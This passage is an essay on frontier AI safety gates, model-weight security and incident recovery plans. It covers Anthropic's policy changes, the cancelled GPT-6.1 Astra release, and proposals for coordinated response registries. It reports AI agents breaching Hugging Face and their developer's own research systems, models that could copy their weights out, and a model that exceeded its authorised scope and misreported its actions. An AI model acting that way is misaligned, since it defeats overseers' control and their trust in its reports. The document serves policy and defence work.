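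The case also shows how hard it is to share a model with only a few people. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have broken in. He offered no evidence, though a state would have had more resources than a chat group.

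### Threats from the developer's own models

A model that can reach research computers has some of the opportunities of a dishonest employee, but security plans usually assume that the thief is a person. Background checks and the fear of prison don't apply to a model, and it can work much faster than a person. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as Underhill reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026).

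Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to address the risk that a model might copy its own weights out, but acknowledges that RAND did not design them for this. Developers will probably need additional controls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the July incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

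Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that replaced it. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access or data theft, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

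That could take an hour even if everything works. In an hour, 4.5 terabytes could leave over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, more than the whole model in the earlier example. At 10 megabits a second, only 4.5 gigabytes could leave, less than half a percent of the model. An hour is therefore fast enough with the limit in place, and the monitoring means that somebody acts within that time.

### Secret theft and public leaks

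Someone who steals a model's weights may keep them secret or publish them. The two outcomes endanger different people and leave the developer with different options.

| | Secret theft by a state | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can misuse the copy | The state and anyone it shares the copy with | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Whether the developer knows | Perhaps not for years | Usually within days |
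| What warning is possible | None until someone detects the theft | A public warning almost at once |
| Whether defenders can use the copy too | No | Yes |

A public leak is probably worse than theft by a state if the main danger is that a model lets unskilled people do something they otherwise couldn't, such as make a known virus. Most states have strong reasons not to give terrorists that ability, and those with advanced weapons programmes may gain little from it themselves. After a leak, as with LLaMA in 2023, anyone can try to use the model for this purpose. However, cloud companies could refuse to run a large leaked model, whereas a state can run its copy on its own machines.

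Secret theft may be worse than a public leak if the model's abilities are most useful to an organisation with money and skilled staff. A state could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research or to look for flaws in another country's power grid. The software makers who could fix those flaws would have no particular reason to hurry, because they would not know that an adversary had the model.

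Weights stolen in secret can also leak later. American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's figures, relied on a hacking tool widely traced to the US National Security Agency. A state that steals a model's weights may guard them no better, so a developer that learns of a theft should not assume that the stolen copy will stay with the thief.

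### What tight security costs

Strict security slows research. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the pause. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These measures were meant to contain the models as well as protect their weights, so preventing theft alone would take less time and computing power.

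RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the number fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, though researchers who need to inspect or change the weights directly would still lose some freedom.

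Protecting weights also limits outside scrutiny, because each independent tester with full access to them is another possible route for a thief. Having testers work on the developer's secured machines removes most of the risk but leaves the developer in control of their tools and time. Scrutiny of the security measures is limited too, because publishing details that would reassure the public could also help an attacker. Anthropic's policy is to disclose that each redaction exists and, when it uses outside reviewers, to let them judge whether the redactions are reasonable.

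Some people would argue that money spent protecting weights is wasted if another developer will soon publish similar ones. RAND agrees that guarding a copy has no value once the same weights are public, and Google DeepMind accepts that stronger security brings limited benefit if comparable public models have weaker protection. Open models are only months behind, so a developer could spend two years building defences for a model that others can match in six months.

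A secure data centre protects each new model in turn, including during the months when nobody else has an equivalent and software makers can repair flaws. Theft can shorten that period, because the thief gets the model's abilities immediately and can build on them. Others may also not catch up on the most dangerous abilities, because developers who have them may choose not to release them. A developer can sensibly relax its protection once people can download a model that matches its own in the abilities that matter, but not just because it expects this to happen soon.

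## What a recovery plan must contain when gates can fail

A developer that tests its models carefully and guards their weights well will still approve some models it should have stopped. If its gate misses 5% of dangerous models, the chance that it stops ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Even if every developer's gate misses only 1%, and the industry builds fifty dangerous models, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, again close to 40%.

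| Share of dangerous models missed | Chance that at least one of 10 passes | Chance that at least one of 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

These figures assume that misses are independent, meaning that a gate that misses one model is no more likely to miss the next. Tests probably share blind spots, because developers copy one another's methods and sometimes hire the same outside testers. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that one blind spot lets all ten models through, and otherwise the gate stops them all. The chance of any failure then falls from 40% to 5%, but the average number of dangerous models that get through is 0.5 either way. Shared blind spots therefore make failures rarer but larger, and a plan designed for one escaped model at a time might have to handle ten at once.

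Independence also determines how much a second gate helps. If an outside evaluator also misses 5%, and its misses are independent of the developer's, both miss the same model only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in ten models falls to about 2.5%. If the evaluator only reruns the developer's tests, the chance stays at 40%.

No developer knows its own miss rate, since a dangerous model that passes looks like a safe one until somebody misuses it.

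### How organisations weaken their gates

The people who run a gate can also fail. If tests catch 95% of dangerous models but managers approve one in twenty of those caught, nearly 10% of dangerous models get past the gate. The chance that at least one of ten dangerous models gets past is then 64%, compared with 40% if managers block every model the tests catch.

Microsoft released WizardLM-2 without the required toxicity test. Time pressure is usually harder to see than a skipped test. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), testing models every three months forced staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so in 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. Evidence can also arrive too late. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, but such studies take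 so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Developers also move thresholds. Anthropic's list is unusually open about this, so the examples below don't show that it is laxer than its competitors.

- In October 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further evaluation, where previously this had triggered stricter safeguards automatically.
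- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that level has to stop.
- In April and July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research, which had proved hard to define.

Anthropic gives a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. In May 2025, for example, it argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. But when the company changes a threshold just as a model approaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or just made the rule easier to meet. One protection would be to apply the old threshold to any model already in testing, and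 the new one only to later models.

### What Anthropic changed in its pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that these levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

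Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that general commitment with regular risk reports, published safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding, and a few commitments that depend on competitors. The first two commitments in this table cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
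|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
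| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

Competitive pressure is strongest in the last situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover, but nobody can enforce a promise to consider pausing. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

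Anthropic (2026) explained the change when it announced version 3. It said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that later levels required. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

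In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi says that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now see safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees saying that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but never that the policy depended on competitors adopting similar ones. The commenter argues that if the policy had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that down.

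The critics are right that an unconditional promise became a conditional one. But the change may not have made anyone less safe, because a promise protects nobody if the company would abandon it as soon as it became burdensome. The softer goals have also produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early. By its own assessment, Anthropic met its target of matching the outsiders it pays to find them. But that goal never required Anthropic to hold back a product.

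### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's gates compare

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at each level of dangerous ability, whereas Google DeepMind's recommends a level of security. The names of the levels are confusing because Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" for biology, which covers help for people with basic training, roughly matches OpenAI's High, the lower of its two levels.

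Both companies also let themselves adjust their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor's release only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, whereas Google DeepMind judges whether security is adequate only by what other developers do. Someone writing a recovery plan at any of the three companies should therefore assume that the gate may become less strict when a competitor behaves recklessly, which is also when an incident is most likely.

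### Two releases that developers stopped

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of how it reported the actions it had taken. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

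This is good evidence that a gate can stop a finished product weeks before its launch. The delay seems to have been short, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version, on 17 November. The two evaluations measured how the model behaved, whereas OpenAI's framework mainly tracks dangerous abilities. OpenAI may therefore have based its decision to stop the release more on its staff's judgement than on a threshold that outsiders could have checked.

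Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The difficulty for a recovery plan is that different managers, or the same managers in a worse financial quarter, might have released Astra 6.1.

Anthropic made a similar decision nine months after dropping its pause commitment. On 30 November 2026 it said it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause on the general release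 of new advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down and proposes laws requiring testing, audits and limits on speed.

A company may still pause without a binding promise to do so, and pausing may not upset investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though one day's price is weak evidence. But hospitals, software makers and governments can't base their plans on a pause they learn about only on the day it happens.

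### Mengesha's case for coordinated response

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best use of resources against the very worst risks, but thinks further effort may now achieve more in response. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably let some failures through.

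Mengesha attributes the neglect to companies' incentives. A company that pays for emergency staff and drills bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Vague plans also leave managers free to bargain with regulators and competitors. As a result, nobody has agreed what to do if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's servers but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

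Uncertainty about other people's plans makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

Suppose a leaked model can break into a common type of hospital server. The developer plans to publish the technical details once the server's maker has a fix ready, but the maker plans to start on a fix once it has those details. A cloud company plans to block customers from running the model when the government asks, and the government plans to ask once the developer has confirmed how dangerous the model is. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the developer and the maker waiting for each other.

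Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the filings, which should reveal a deadlock like the one over the hospital servers. They could restrict access to sensitive filings. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

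A first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a handful of companies could try it without waiting for a treaty. However, Mengesha presents no trial showing that it works. The paper also credits developers with firm commitments to withhold models that lack safeguards, citing policies from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment, which makes preparing a response more urgent. Developers don't neglect response entirely, though. Anthropic now plans to identify the most likely routes to new biological and chemical weapons and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

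Mehta proposes something similar for the step after a warning. A government clearinghouse would pass reports to standing groups of defenders, with separate groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. The groups would be independent of the companies reporting to them and would agree on their first moves in advance. Mehta acknowledges that neither American agency suggested for the role has the legal power to demand such reports.

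### Whether plans give false comfort

A long plan can make people less careful. The Swiss regulator judged Credit Suisse's emergency plans ready to use about a year before the authorities decided not to use them. Mengesha warns that companies may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or describe responses that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

A recovery plan can increase expected harm if it leads managers to accept a weaker gate. Suppose a dangerous model would do harm of 100 and the gate misses 5% of such models, so the expected harm from each is 5. A plan that prevents 40% of the harm cuts this to 3. But if the plan reassures managers and they accept a gate that misses 10%, the expected harm rises to 6, which is more than it was with the original gate and no plan. For a faulty hosted model, where the plan might prevent 95% of the harm, the expected harm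 would be only 0.5 even with the weaker gate.

The objection is therefore strong for irreversible failures and weak for recoverable ones. It is compatible with Mengesha's argument as long as a developer never counts its response plan as a reason to release a model that could do irreversible harm. One part of the registry would break that rule, because Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans might earn lighter regulation. Mengesha's other suggested rewards, government contracts and access to public computing power, would be safer.

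### What every entry needs

A plan should have an entry for each failure in the developer's register and separate the failures that can be undone from those that can't. Every entry should name the event that triggers it, the person who decides, and a deputy in case that person is unavailable. It should also give the time the response took in the last exercise, because estimates made without an exercise usually leave out the time spent finding the right person. Any outside organisation with a task in the plan should have agreed to it in writing.

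| | Faulty hosted model | Escaped weights | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Restore safe service | Limit further harm | Keep essential functions running and preserve evidence |
| First action | Restrict or switch off the model | Warn the people who can reduce the danger | Secure the remaining models and records |
| Who must help | Cloud partners, customers | Software makers, platforms, governments | Emergency services, investigators |
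| What it cannot do | Undo harm already done | Recover the copies | Bring back the dead |

### Restoring a hosted model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) provides most of what this part of the plan needs. It describes five ways to restrict a hosted model: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use it, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. A developer can combine these and choose the mildest mix that deals with the danger. The paper's process, adapted from cybersecurity, has four stages: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the restriction, and recovery with a review.

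In one hypothetical case, a company raises the limit on how many requests each customer can make per hour. The higher limit makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent, and some people use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It had to approve them beforehand because an incident leaves no time to identify them among thousands of customers.

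The developer should also keep an earlier version of the model ready to run, tell safety-critical customers what to use in its place, and write into its contracts that it may restrict the service without notice. It should not declare the incident over until someone has searched the logs for earlier misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework, so escaped weights need a separate part of the plan.

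### Containing escaped weights

This part of the plan should begin by stating that the developer cannot get the copies back. Otherwise, staff will spend the first day on takedown requests, which are worth sending but should not delay the warnings.

Whom to warn first depends on how the weights escaped. After a public leak, attackers already know about the model, so an immediate public warning gives away little. After a secret theft, the developer should usually start by privately warning governments and the makers of vulnerable software, so they can start work before the thief knows anyone has noticed. The plan should set a date for going public, or the private stage may go on indefinitely.

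Defenders need more than a warning. The developer can prepare a package for them while the model is still in testing:

- the most dangerous things testers got the model to do after removing its safeguards;
- the software flaws it found, sent only to the people who can repair them;
- any hidden marks that help investigators recognise the model or altered copies of it;
- priority access to a hosted model at least as capable, for people making repairs.

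Someone also has to watch what happens to the copies. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models, altered versions on public sites, and warnings that companies share with one another. They consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm, which is a reason to agree beforehand on who does what.

If the weights escaped because a gate failed, the developer should suspect every other model that passed the same tests, since tests that miss a problem in one model can miss it in others. The plan should list those models, restrict the hosted ones until staff have retested them, and stop any planned release that relies on the same evidence.

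### Keeping functions and evidence after a catastrophe

After mass casualties, the developer's own recovery matters much less than a few functions that other people need. Somebody has to guard the remaining model weights, keep monitoring the models that are still running, and maintain any service that hospitals or rescuers depend on. Key staff may be dead, ill, under arrest or looking after their families, and the company may be insolvent within days. The plan should therefore set aside money for these functions, train people in more than one city, and name an organisation that has agreed to take over if the company can't continue.

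Investigators will need the exact version of the model, the logs of its use, the test results and the record of who approved it. Routine deletion can destroy some of this. If a developer keeps customers' data for 30 days and an attacker spent 70 days preparing, the data from the first 40 days will be gone by the time of the attack. An automatic hold on deletion would save the rest. Keeping suspicious requests for longer might save some of the earlier data, but would reduce customers' privacy.

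The developer also has a motive to lose evidence that might ruin it. An outside custodian should therefore hold copies of the test results and approvals, updated at each release. Investigators can use them to quickly check whether other companies' models share the flaw, which may be the only way this evidence can still save lives.

### Claims an auditor should reject

Some sentences in a recovery plan sound like safeguards but describe things that nobody can do or check. An auditor can often find them by asking who would carry out the action and on which machines.

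| Claim in the plan | Why to reject it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The model will be withdrawn" (open weights) | The developer can delete only its own files | A list of platforms to notify, and help for defenders |
| "Users will receive a patched version" (open weights) | Anyone who wants the dangerous version will keep it | Repairs to the systems the model could attack |
| "The licence prohibits harmful use" | Attackers can ignore it, and later copies often omit it | Evidence that the model is safe without the licence |
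| "Stolen copies will be deleted" | Nobody can verify it | A response that assumes the copies survive |
| "We can switch the model off immediately" (hosted) | Cloud partners and internal decisions take time | The time measured in the last exercise |
| "We will pause if the risk is unacceptable" | It names no test, no decision-maker and no effect of competition | A threshold, a person, and the conditions that would cancel the pause |
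| "Two independent reviews approved it" | Both may have used the same tests | A description of how their methods differed |
| "The authorities will coordinate the response" | They may lack the power or the staff | A named office that has accepted the task and practised it |
| "Insurance covers catastrophic losses" | Policies have limits and exclusions, and money can't replace lives | The limit, the exclusions, and who pays above it |

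An auditor should cross out these claims and check what remains of each entry for an irreversible failure. If nothing left in the entry would limit the harm in time, rewording it won't help, and the developer has to rely on the gate to prevent that failure. The auditor should then examine the gate as if no plan existed, starting with whether anyone has the power to stop a release and has ever used it.
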